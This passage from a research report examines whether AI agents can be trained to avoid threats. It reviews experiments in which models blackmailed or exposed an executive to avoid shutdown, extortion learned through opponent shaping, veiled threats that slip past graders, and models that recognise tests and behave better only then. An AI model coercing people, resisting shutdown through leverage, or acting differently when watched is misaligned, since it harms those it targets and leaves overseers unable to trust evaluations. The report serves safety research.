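A rate of 96 per cent means that the model resorted to blackmail in 96 out of 100 runs of one carefully designed emergency. We can infer almost nothing from it about how often the model would blackmail someone in an ordinary week of reading email. It does show that training had not given the model a firm rule against blackmail, since a firm rule would have held in a contrived emergency too.

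Comparing developers on these figures would also be unfair, because Anthropic had repeatedly revised the prompts to make two of its own models, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4, more likely to misbehave. Those revisions partly explain the two models' high rates. The results for Gemini, Grok and GPT-4.1 are more informative, because the researchers had not tailored the prompts to them. Models that did well here might have behaved worse if the prompts had been tailored to them too.

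Some of the most aggressive runs contained no threat. In one, Claude Sonnet 3.6 posed as an automated security system and wrote to Kyle's wife about his affair, so that the crisis would keep him too busy to go through with the shutdown. In another, Gemini 2.5 Flash told the entire staff about the affair. An agent averse only to making threats could still do either. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) reports a related pattern from a coercion experiment, in which two Claude models threatened their counterparts in under 1 per cent of transcripts but used a punitive tool in about a quarter.

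In an earlier demonstration, Claude Sonnet 3.6 made a threat without stating it outright. It wrote to Kyle that it had information which could affect "corporate and personal outcomes" and that the next seven minutes would decide whether they handled the matter professionally. In its reasoning, it noted that the message avoided explicit threats and left room for denial. Kyle would have understood the threat, but a grader who looked only for sentences of the form "if you do this, I will do that" would have missed it.

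### Do models threaten less when they suspect a test?

Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 in its prompt that it was either in an evaluation or in real use, and that it should first work out which. In 500 runs, the model stated that it was in an evaluation 65 per cent of the time and that the situation was real 21 per cent of the time. It blackmailed in 6.5 per cent of the runs where it stated that it was in an evaluation, and in 55 per cent of those where it stated that the situation was real.

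Tests may understate how often such a model would blackmail in real use, but Anthropic acknowledges that a model's stated reasoning may not match what drives its behaviour. The notice itself also greatly reduced blackmail. Even if Claude Opus 4 had blackmailed in every run where it gave no verdict, the overall rate would have been 30 per cent, compared with at least 86 per cent without the notice. Being asked to think about its situation may have made the model more careful, whatever it concluded.

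Manager Coercion Bench suggests the opposite, though from very few cases. CaML could read the full reasoning of only one of the six models, DeepSeek, which recognised the test in 10 of 30 conversations when it was Atlas's manager. In those conversations it tended to threaten Atlas's existence. With the peer framing, it recognised the test in only 4 of 30, while its threats stayed near the maximum. A model may take an office drama for a game and play along, yet see a blackmail opportunity as a trap. If so, recognising a test does not shift the results in a predictable direction, and no fixed adjustment can correct the published rates.

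CaML suggests hiding what a test measures instead of trying to hide that it is a test. Ozerov compares this to psychology experiments, whose participants know that they are being studied but not why. He also asks whether the benchmark is obsolete for any model trained on the paper. A model that has learned what Atlas is for could behave well only toward Atlas.

### Threats in simulated nuclear crises

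War games let models threaten opponents that can retaliate. Payne's paper cites two early studies of such games. Rivera and colleagues (2024) observed that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts, and Lamparth and colleagues (2024) found models more aggressive than human national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intended move and then secretly chose its actual move from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both moves took effect at the same time.

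The models made 285 threats of the explicit form "if you do X, I will do Y". GPT-5.2 made 241 of them, Claude 34 and Gemini 10. Part of this difference comes from the length of the games. Judging by the number of forecasts each model made, GPT-5.2 played about 280 turns, Claude 190 and Gemini 180. GPT-5.2 therefore made roughly 86 threats per 100 turns, Claude 18 and Gemini 6.

These figures are weak evidence of what the models would do unprompted, because the format required a conditional statement of resolve every turn, and in a nuclear crisis such a statement will often be a threat. The rules also rewarded aggression by giving territory to the side that escalated further. The more interesting result is how differently the three models behaved under the same rules.

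Gemini made the fewest threats by this count, but it was the only model that deliberately chose all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, when random accidents built into the game escalated a lesser nuclear choice to the maximum. Claude threatened a strategic nuclear strike in 64 per cent of its games but never reached all-out war.

Many of GPT-5.2's threats may also have been deterrent. Payne quotes one in which it promises to respond if the other side advances further or uses nuclear weapons. An agent with a targeted aversion could make that threat, but not a threat to destroy a country that refuses to give up its territory. The count of 285 includes both kinds, so it does not measure how many threats an aversion should have prevented.

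Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of the 285 threats, or 27 per cent. Showing that the threats caused this would require comparing that rate with how often opponents de-escalate when nobody has threatened them. Payne argues that rivals learned to ignore GPT-5.2 because it made threats without following through. The rivals' private assessments support this, but their next moves do not. They de-escalated after 27 per cent of GPT-5.2's threats, about as often as after Claude's (29 per cent).

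GPT-5.2's restraint also depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline. In games without one, it lost all four of its matches against other models, and the median of its most extreme moves was 175 on a scale that ends at 1,000. With a deadline, that median rose to 900 and it won six of eight matches. The two kinds of game also used different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference, and 21 games is a small sample. Still, anyone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in the games without a deadline would have called it peaceful. Its restraint was not a disposition in the sense used here, because it was not stable across situations.

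The accidents are especially relevant to targeted aversion. They occurred in 18 of the 21 games, and only the side that had the accident knew that the escalation was unintended. The game prompted the models to consider telling their opponents, but none did so explicitly, and the opponents mistook the accidents for deliberate aggression. An agent that may threaten only aggressors would have judged threats permissible after each of these mistakes.

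### An attack on a maintainer's reputation

When Anthropic published its blackmail experiments, it knew of no such behaviour in real deployments. An incident in February 2026 came fairly close. An account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) recounts that Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's maintainers, closed the proposal, which was clearly the work of an AI. The account replied with a link to a blog post accusing him of prejudice.

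Shambaugh's account, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, describes the post as an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code. He considers it the first case of its kind outside a test. By the definitions used here, the post was attempted coercion, because the agent harmed someone who had every right to refuse. It was not obviously a threat, since these accounts mention no warning before it appeared. It would have been a threat if the agent had offered to take the post down in return for accepting the code.

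It is harder to establish how much of this the agent did on its own. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the person running the agent came forward anonymously and called it a social experiment. He was using OpenClaw, a program for running autonomous agents, and says he neither ordered the post nor read it before publication. He has apologised to Shambaugh. An anonymous operator has an obvious reason to blame the software. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* refers to an "alleged AI agent" and notes that much of the supposed AI behaviour on Moltbook, a social network for such agents, was clearly people pretending.

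Even if the operator is telling the truth, we learn little from the case about any particular model, because he rotated between several from different developers. We also can't use it to estimate how often agents respond this way, because we would need to know how many had their code rejected and moved on, and nobody writes about those. Public reports may also miss cases where blackmail worked, since a person who gives in has good reason to keep quiet.

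## Can training produce the disposition, and will it hold in new situations?

Most of the models in the previous section were not asked to threaten anyone, but many of them did. Evidently, training can teach an agent to threaten, or fail to stop it from threatening, without any developer intending this. A developer who wants an agent that will not threaten others therefore has to find out where the threats come from.

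### How training can teach threats

Macé and colleagues describe four ways training might make an AI system spiteful. A cause of spite is not always a cause of threats, or the reverse, because an agent can threaten without spite and can harm others without threatening them.

Spite can work as a commitment device, and when other agents give in to a spiteful agent, training reinforces the spite. This leads directly to threats, because the reward comes from targets that yield. It happens only if the training partners notice the agent's spite and adjust to it.

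Training can also reward agents directly for harming others. Suppose A has 10 points and B has 13 near the end of a training match, and A can take the action from the basic game that removes 10 points from B and 2 from A, leaving A with 8 and B with 3. Attacking lowers A's reward if the developer rewards each agent for its own points. But if the developer rewards whichever agent finishes ahead, A wins by attacking, and training makes such attacks more common. In a match among 100 agents, the same attack gets A past one rival at most, and losing 2 points may drop it behind several others. Rewarding rank therefore encourages harm most strongly when there are few players.

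But rewarding two agents, A and B, by rank teaches them to harm each other more than to threaten each other. If only the winner gets a reward, all defeats are equally bad for B, so A can't get B to concede by threatening a worse one. With three agents and a prize for second place, A could threaten to push B into last place unless B lets A win.

Developers train language models on zero-sum games. *SPIRAL* (2025) describes a method for improving a model's reasoning by having it play two-player games against itself, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* mentions research on whether training on such games makes models spiteful in general, but the group had not yet published its results.

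Models also imitate people. Macé and colleagues worry about human demonstrators who retaliate when it does them no good, and about negotiators, who often overestimate how much their interests conflict with the other side's. Human writing contains many threats, from ransom notes to films about murderous computers, so a model can learn from it to make threats without becoming spiteful.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic researchers Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) give a similar explanation for the blackmail in the company's experiments. They report that the safety training of the Claude 4 models was almost entirely chat, with no examples of agents using tools. They think Claude took the emails about the affair as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in such a story would. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI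 in the story had a name other than Claude.

The last of the four routes is faulty generalisation. Agents in training might keep their agreements because each would punish any breach with unlimited retaliation. If no agent breaches an agreement, none carries out the punishment, so training never corrects its severity. Macé and colleagues point out that such a policy could survive training. The same applies to extortion, because an agent whose threats always succeed in training never has to carry one out, and so never learns what it would lose by doing so.

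Fine-tuning a model on one kind of misconduct can also make it malicious in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The Center on Long-Term Risk helped develop a partial remedy called inoculation prompting, in which the training prompts explicitly request the misconduct so that the model is less likely to do it when nobody asks.

### Agents that steer what others learn

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and repeats those that earn more reward, has produced extortion more directly. An ordinary learning agent treats other agents as part of its surroundings and adjusts to whatever they currently do. An agent that uses opponent shaping also considers how its moves will change what the others learn. If it cooperates only after the other player has cooperated often, the other player learns to cooperate more, and the shaping agent can then take more than its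 share.

Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, trained such an agent on the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In their version, each player gets −1 per round when both cooperate and −2 when both defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and the other player gets −3. The shaper could change its strategy after each game its opponent learned from, and its reward was its total score over 100 such games. Against an ordinary learner, it averaged −0.51 per round, while the learner averaged −2.14. The learner would have done better by always defecting, which guarantees at least −2, but it improved its play only a little at a time, and the shaper kept switching between extortion and defection before the learner could adapt.

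Lu and colleagues also matched the shaper with an opponent that always found the best reply to the shaper's next strategy. The shaper then learned something close to the extortion strategies of Press and Dyson, without being programmed to. In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023), every shaping method tested on a long prisoner's dilemma also reached extortion-like play. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) reports that its agents learned strategies close to Press and Dyson's.

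The game of Chicken comes closer to a threat than extortion in the prisoner's dilemma, which is hard bargaining. Two drivers head toward each other. If only one swerves, the other gains 1 at that driver's expense, but if both go straight, each loses 100. Lu and colleagues found that an earlier shaping method, LOLA, learned to go straight and force its opponent to swerve. It gained 0.94 on average against an ordinary learner but lost 85.96 against a copy of itself, because both kept going straight.

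*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) extended this work to language models. Two copies of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, played five episodes of 20 rounds. One copy, the opponent, was updated after every episode. The other, the shaper, was updated only after all five, so its reward depended on how its play had changed the opponent. The table shows the average payoff per round after training.

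| Game | Two ordinary learners, each | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, shaper gets a bonus for mutual cooperation | 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |
| Stag hunt (both gain most by coordinating) | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |

The same technique led the shaper to exploit its opponent or help it, depending on what the shaper was rewarded for. These results come from one small model that could only choose between two moves, and Garcia Segura and colleagues note that agents able to talk might influence each other quite differently.

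Other agents can still shape a language model after its developer stops training it, because the model also adapts to what it reads during a conversation. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found this in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. They trained an agent against many randomly chosen fixed strategies, so that it learned to work out which one it faced and play the best reply. When they froze this agent and trained a new one against it, the new agent learned to extort it.

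When Weis and colleagues trained two of the extortioners against each other, each pushed the other toward cooperation, and both ended up cooperating. Agents that trained half the time against each other and half against random strategies also learned to cooperate. Agents that trained only against each other, or that knew from the start whom they were facing, ended up defecting. A developer who penalised everything that looks like extortion might therefore remove the pressure that produced cooperation. A penalty only on threats, as this report defines them, would keep that pressure, because the extortioners did nothing worse than withhold cooperation.

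### Changing what training rewards

Macé and colleagues suggest judging agents by their own scores instead of their rank, and replacing zero-sum games with other tasks that teach the same skills. Both changes remove a reward for pure harm, but neither creates an aversion to threats. In the basic game, if training partners give in nine times in ten, each threat still earns 3.4 on average, so training will reinforce threats.

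Ordinary training can undo a model's existing tendency to cooperate. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several open-source models on three games in which players gain by cooperating but are tempted to take more. The models had picked up cooperative habits from human text, but they all became greedy when the researchers rewarded each agent for its own score. The greedy agents could then exploit even advanced commercial models.

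A developer could fill the training games with partners that always refuse, so that the agent loses 2 whenever it makes a threat. The agent might then learn only that these partners refuse. The agents of Weis and colleagues learned to identify their partner within a single game and adapt to it. An agent with that skill could start threatening as soon as it met a partner that yields.

Macé and colleagues also suggest giving agents some reward for benefiting others. An agent that cared enough about its target would gain nothing from threatening it. But when Garcia Segura and colleagues rewarded their shaper for the sum of both players' payoffs, the stable outcome became one in which the shaper cooperated and its opponent defected. An agent trained this way may be harmless because others can exploit it.

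Piche and colleagues avoided this problem with a shaping method called Advantage Alignment. Training reinforces moves that help the opponent if earlier rounds went better than expected for the agent, and moves that hurt the opponent if they went worse. The trained agents learned tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. In the more complex games, they cooperated with cooperative players and resisted exploitation by greedy ones. This resembles a mild form of targeted aversion, since the agents act against players who have harmed them, but the worst they can do is take more than their share.

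Instead of changing the games, a developer can filter a model's training examples, or search for situations that provoke coercion and penalise the coercion. How well penalties work depends on how well the grader detects threats. Suppose a threat earns 3.4, the penalty is 10, and the grader catches 80 per cent of open threats but 20 per cent of veiled ones. An open threat then loses 4.6 on average and a veiled one gains 1.4, so training will replace open threats with veiled ones. Claude Sonnet 3.6 wrote such a veiled threat to the executive in Anthropic's scenario. The penalty must also cover harm inflicted without warning.

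### How Anthropic reduced blackmail

The best evidence that training can suppress a form of coercion comes from Kutasov and colleagues. They first generated thousands of scenarios much like the blackmail test and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on responses in which the AI behaves well. They then measured the model's average rate of misbehaviour across three test scenarios, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

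| Further training given to Claude Sonnet 4 | Average misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar scenarios | 15% |
| The same, with the AI reasoning about its values | about 3% |
| The same, with almost three times as much text | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | about 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewrite to fit the constitution | 19% |

Examples of good behaviour alone achieved little. The researchers got better examples by giving the model extra instructions while it wrote its responses, such as to be open about its uncertainty and work within established rules. They removed these instructions before training. The new responses explained why the AI would not do wrong, while the earlier ones had often just ignored the opportunity to do wrong. This supports the earlier suggestion that a ban on threats should come with its reasons.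 However, the instructions may have improved the responses in other ways too, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the reasons.

The advice examples are more surprising, because in them the user is tempted to break a rule and the AI only gives advice. They worked as well as the largest set of blackmail-like scenarios, with about 3 million tokens (short pieces of text) instead of 85 million. Claude wrote a first answer to each dilemma and then revised it using the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution. Most of the benefit depended on that revision.

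In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AIs behave admirably. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. The stories were not about blackmail, and in many of them a character calmly handles an ordinary but difficult conversation. Kutasov and colleagues do not know whether the stories have to portray psychological health, as theirs did, or any stories about kind AIs would work.

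They also tested the models on a broader automated assessment, with situations unlike those in training. The model trained on advice did best. Training on blackmail-like scenarios lowered the rate in the original tests but hardly improved behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic saw the same pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on such scenarios. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training used the broader methods.

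According to The Next Web (2026), every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail evaluation and its companion tests. Haiku 4.5's score is weak evidence, because Anthropic had trained that model, too, on scenarios resembling the test. Later models' scores are better evidence, although Kutasov and colleagues say that these scores guarantee nothing about behavior outside the tests. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that newer models from several developers, including Anthropic, still misbehave in other ways in new simulated scenarios.

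None of this work was meant to make an agent averse to threatening other agents. But Anthropic has used the broader methods on every model since Claude Opus 4.5, including both Claude models that hardly ever threatened Atlas on Manager Coercion Bench. Atlas is an AI with no affair to expose, so the training may have carried over to a different kind of threat. However, Anthropic changed many other things between models, and the Claude models had little to gain by threatening Atlas.

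### Choosing among several models

Forethought suggests another approach for traits that appear fairly often without special effort, such as an absence of spite. A developer trains several models under different conditions, tests them all and deploys the one that does best. Forethought reasons that fine-tuning a model until it passes a test may produce a shallow fix that covers only the kinds of case the developer can test. A model that passes without such tuning is more likely to have a trait that also holds in other cases.

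Suppose one model in five has a real aversion to threats and always passes a test for it, while the others pass 30 per cent of the time. A model that passes then has a 45 per cent chance of having the aversion. If the developer has also trained all the models on the test, the others might pass 90 per cent of the time, and a pass would raise the chance only from 20 to 22 per cent. A developer who wants to select models this way therefore needs to keep some tests out of training. Forethought still calls the approach a "hail-mary", partly because the models might recognise the test and fake the result.

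### Why a trained aversion may not last

Training can only reward what an agent does in the situations it meets, and very different dispositions can produce the same behaviour there. Suppose three agents play the basic game against targets that yield three times in four. The first applies a fixed internal penalty of 4 to each threat it makes, the second gives its target's losses half the weight of its own, and the third follows a rule against threats. None of them threatens, so training rewards them equally. If the stakes become a hundred times larger, the first agent starts to threaten. If targets also become more timid and yield nine times in ten, the second does too.

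Varying the stakes in training would help tell these agents apart. But as Forethought points out, developers cannot easily show an AI the situations that matter most, in which humans no longer fully control it. They can describe such a situation, but the AI may mistake the description for fiction or a test.

Later training may also weaken the aversion. Kutasov and colleagues found that models which had first studied the constitution kept their lead throughout reinforcement learning. This is encouraging, but that reinforcement learning also rewarded harmless behaviour. A company that later trains its agent on negotiations, and rewards it for the price it obtains, would give it an incentive to threaten. The greedy agents of Piche and colleagues show that this kind of training can erode cooperative habits.

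Bad habits from later training may also spread. Yudelson and Ivanov trained two models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on coding tasks that they could pass by cheating. The models learned to cheat, then cheated in tasks with a quite different structure. An agent that learns in price negotiations that threats work might use them elsewhere, though nobody seems to have tested this. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating.

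How much early training matters depends on how an AI's goals form. One of two possibilities that Macé and colleagues consider is that goals depend heavily on the order of training. In that case, the AI first acquires a loose set of motives that help it earn reward, and these later become a lasting goal. Once it understands its training, it may behave well only to protect that goal. A developer would then have to instil the aversion to threatening others early, and predict both which motives training will produce and what they will become. Developers can't yet make either prediction with confidence.

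Alternatively, the order of training stages may matter little, and the model's final goal may depend only on what training as a whole rewards and which solutions are easiest to learn. An early course in ethics would then achieve little if a later stage rewarded threats. Teaching the constitution before reinforcement learning makes most sense if the order matters, but removing rewards for threats from every stage helps either way.

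Macé and colleagues focus on spite because they expect agents to preserve their preferences, while other parts of their behaviour change more easily. If they are right, an aversion to making threats that is only a habit or a rule is less likely to last. An agent that avoids threats but does not care about their victims has no reason to keep this restraint if it can revise its own behaviour, or to build it into a successor.

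### Is it an easy target?

For comparison, *Risk-Averse AIs* calls risk aversion a broad and easily rewarded target. The paper recommends that an agent's utility from wealth *w* be close to 1 − e^(−α*w*), where a larger α means more caution. With α = 0.01, a certain $40 has a utility of 0.330 and a 50% chance of $100 has an expected utility of 0.316, so the agent should take the $40. A grader can calculate the right answer to any such choice.

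Training has a broad target because many values of α, the AI's degree of risk aversion, would work. In the paper's example, an AI thinks that a rebellion has a 50 per cent chance of success and that humans have a 51 per cent chance of keeping their promise to pay it. With α = 0.01, an offer of about $394 is enough to keep it from rebelling. If α is 10,000 times smaller, the price rises to about $3.94 million, which may still be affordable for a very capable system. But α can also be too high, since an extremely risk-averse agent would rather steal $10 with near certainty than wait for a larger payment that might not come.

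An agent's aversion to threats doesn't need to have a precise strength. An agent that would make a threat only for a thousand times the usual prize is about as useful to most owners as one that would need a million times. There is less room for error in what the agent counts as a threat. An agent with too wide a definition becomes timid. If the definition is too narrow, the agent will still extort people, using polite language that it doesn't count as a threat.

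A developer can reward the aversion accurately in a game with stated payoffs, because the developer knows the baseline and can label every threat correctly, much as a grader can score a gamble. Rewards are less accurate in ordinary negotiations, where the grader has to judge what each side was entitled to. A developer could train mainly on games and hope that the aversion carries over to conversation. Training for risk aversion similarly relies on behavior carrying over from small gambles to decisions about whether to rebel. The advice experiment shows that training sometimes does carry over to very different situations.

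The comparison with risk aversion seems fair to me, if somewhat generous, for a blanket aversion with an exception for courts. A targeted aversion is much harder to reward correctly, because a grader who misjudges who started a quarrel rewards the agent for threatening someone who did nothing wrong.

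## Can other agents tell which agents will not threaten?

An aversion to threats benefits an agent's owner more if other agents can recognise it. A partner that knows it won't be threatened doesn't need to spend resources on protection, and a market can shut out threateners only if its members recognise them often enough (more than 4/7 of the time in the earlier trading example). But an agent that does threaten also benefits from seeming not to, so before trusting evidence that an agent won't threaten, a counterpart has to consider whether an extortionist could have produced it just as easily.

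| Evidence | How it can be faked | How it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Past conduct | Behaving well while little is at stake, or starting again under a new name | The owner changes the model, the prompt or the goal |
| Test results | Recognising the test, or submitting a different model | Updates, further training, changed settings |
| Published rules | Announcing rules that training did not instil | The developer revises the rules or releases a model they do not cover |
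| The model's name | Claiming to be another model | The provider updates the model under the same name |
| Code or weights | Showing one program and running another | Any change after the inspection |

### What a clean record is worth

Suppose one agent in five has the aversion and never threatens, while every other agent threatens in one dealing out of ten. An agent without the aversion then has a 0.9²⁰ chance, or about 12 per cent, of making no threat in 20 dealings. An observer who sees an agent make no threat in 20 dealings should raise its estimate that the agent has the aversion from 20 to 67 per cent.

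If half of the agents without the aversion are imitators, which behave perfectly whenever anyone is watching, the same record raises the estimate only to 31 per cent. Further dealings cannot raise it above 33 per cent, because there are two imitators for every agent with the aversion. If all the agents without the aversion are imitators, the estimate stays at 20 per cent.

An agent that is willing to threaten can also gain by first imitating one that is not. In the basic game, if its targets would yield to nine threats in ten, it gives up 68 by making no threats in 20 dealings. It then gains 340 on average from a single threat at a hundred times the stakes.

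Today's agents also make poor use of honest records. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde describes an experiment in which six language models played games where each player is tempted to exploit the others. On a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (full cooperation), the models scored 0.801 when they could sign contracts about payments. They scored only 0.321 when they could see a partner's recent dealings, and 0.227 when they could also see the dealings of the partner's former partners. The models expressed uncertainty about other players' intentions far more often when they had these records than in any other version of the experiment. Tewolde warns that a different reputation system might do better, such as one that lets agents agree on what counts as bad conduct.

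### No threats in 300 runs

A counterpart can also rely on tests. An agent that makes threats at a rate *r* has a (1 − *r*)³⁰⁰ chance of making none in 300 independent runs, which is 5 per cent when *r* is 0.99 per cent. If an agent makes no threats in 300 runs, the test therefore rules out rates above about 1 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. An agent just under that limit would still make almost 100 threats in 10,000 dealings. Ruling out rates above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without a threat.

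The upper limit of 1 per cent holds only if the 300 runs are independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses six paraphrases of each test question but counts the question as the independent unit, because a model tends to answer all six versions alike. If the 300 runs consist of 50 situations in six wordings each, and the wording makes no difference, the tester has only 50 observations and the upper limit rises to about 6 per cent. With ten situations repeated 30 times, it could be as high as 26 per cent.

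Even 300 truly different situations support conclusions only about situations like them. For example, an agent with a fixed internal penalty for threatening could pass because every prize was too small to outweigh the penalty. The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. More runs would not distinguish an agent with a real aversion to threatening from one that imitates it perfectly during the test.

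### Models that recognise a test

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured how well 12 models can distinguish tests from real use by asking them to classify transcripts of 413 tests and 333 real interactions. Its main measure is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real interaction, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models tested from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors, and all three companies have since released newer models. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

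These scores show what models can do when asked. Unprompted, a model might never consider the question, or might consider it and behave the same way regardless. Until recently there was some reason to hope that models that did consider it would behave the same way. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment, which it calls very tentative, that gave two Anthropic models a task that tempts them to cheat, with or without an opening line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line hardly affected Claude Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs without the line and 7 per cent with it.

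A model that recognises a test does not always behave better in it. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in roughly similar real coding work. The models mentioned being tested in 57 to 84 per cent of the test cases and 5 to 24 per cent of the real ones, but all six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points.

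The explanation seems to lie in what the models thought the test was for. When they correctly guessed that it concerned warnings, they succeeded 61 per cent of the time. When they took it for a test of whether they could resist malicious instructions hidden in their material, they succeeded only 23 per cent of the time, presumably because they treated the warnings as part of the attack. A test of threats could fail in the same way. A model that takes it for a test of ethics may behave well, while one that takes it for a test of bargaining skill may threaten freely. (DeepSeek tended to threaten Atlas even when it recognised Manager Coercion Bench as a test.)

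Reading a model's reasoning does not reliably show whether it knows it is being tested. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 has significant awareness of being evaluated but does not always express it. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) reports simulations in which some prompts told the models outright that they were in an evaluation. Even then, GLM 5.3 mentioned this in only 46 per cent of its responses and Claude Fable 5.1 in 29 per cent. Across all versions of the prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 4 of 400 responses. For the two closed models, Perrault and Wilder could see only summaries of the reasoning. The rates at which models mention a test are therefore a lower limit on how often they recognise one.

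### When the agent changes after the test

A good test result applies only to the model as it was when tested. Kaplan notes that providers update models without renaming them, and cites a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart. The balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Businesses also fine-tune models for their own purposes, which can change behaviour unrelated to the new task.

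Kaplan's own experiment shows how a test can miss such a change. He fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, making a chosen share of it subtly harmful. He then asked the model questions about whether it would take more resources or influence than its task required. The table shows the change in the percentage of acceptable answers, compared with the same model fine-tuned only on correct advice.

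| Harmful share of training data | Model reasons before answering | Reasoning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | −5 |
| 50% | −1 | −15 |
| 75% | −1 | −30 |
| 100% | −12 | −43 |

A tester who left the reasoning on would have found nothing wrong with the model trained on 75 per cent harmful advice. The effect of that training would appear when operators shortened or disabled reasoning, which they often do to save time and money. Nobody has run this experiment on threats, but a certificate for a bargaining agent should at least list the settings under which the agent passed.

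Testers also need to state how large a change they could have missed. With 30 questions in six wordings, Kaplan could reliably detect a change of about 3 percentage points in a model that nearly always gave the acceptable answer. For models whose answers varied more, the smallest detectable change was between 6.5 and 11 points. Halving the smallest detectable change requires four times as many questions.

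An owner can also change an agent's behaviour through its prompt, without changing its weights. In Anthropic's experiments, GPT-4.1 used blackmail only when its instructions gave it a goal to defend. Counterparts normally cannot see these instructions. A provider could cryptographically sign each message to prove which model wrote it, but a counterpart would learn little about the agent's disposition from the signature unless it also covered the prompt, the settings and any further training.

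### Restraint for its own sake

An agent that avoids threats only to protect its reputation is a safe partner as long as others can find out what it does. Perrault and Wilder propose a test to distinguish these agents from those that value cooperation itself. The experimenter changes something that affects only how useful cooperation is, such as whether future partners will learn of a decision, and checks whether the agent's behaviour changes.

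In the simulation, each agent earns credits by completing tasks, pays 10 credits per round for its upkeep, and shuts down if its balance falls below zero. It repeatedly chooses between packages that give different amounts to itself and to another model. The other model never learns of the choice in the basic version, but in another version the agent's future partners see its history.

GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 gave more to unfamiliar models when their choices were public, so at least part of their generosity was instrumental. Claude Fable 5.1 valued credits for nearly every counterpart as highly as its own, and let itself be shut down so that the other model could continue. Publicity made little difference to it. Perrault and Wilder conclude that Fable's cooperation mostly did not depend on what it stood to gain. (It was less protective of a model that spent its spare credits on video games.)

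An experimenter could apply the same design to threats by letting an agent negotiate with and without a public record. If the agent made more threats without one, that would suggest it otherwise refrains to protect its reputation. The test works only if the agent believes that its private choices are private, which an ordinary counterpart could hardly arrange. The result may also not generalize to other settings. GPT-5.6 Sol usually gave up its own existence to earn 10,000 credits for a model described as its "continuation", but almost never did so when an otherwise identical description called the model its "fork". Perrault and Wilder doubt that current models have stable dispositions in this area, but expect later models, built for more independent work, to have firmer ones.

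### Reading the other agent's code

Agents could avoid much of this guesswork if they could read each other's decision procedures. In an open-source game, each player submits a program that receives the other player's program as input and then chooses a move. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the idea of a program equilibrium, a set of programs in which no player can gain by changing only their own program.

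Suppose that in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns nothing. If both players submit the program "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, otherwise defect", both earn 3. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and earns at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. The promise to cooperate is credible because the code that expresses it also carries it out. Similarly, a program could trade only with programs that contain no way of making a threat.

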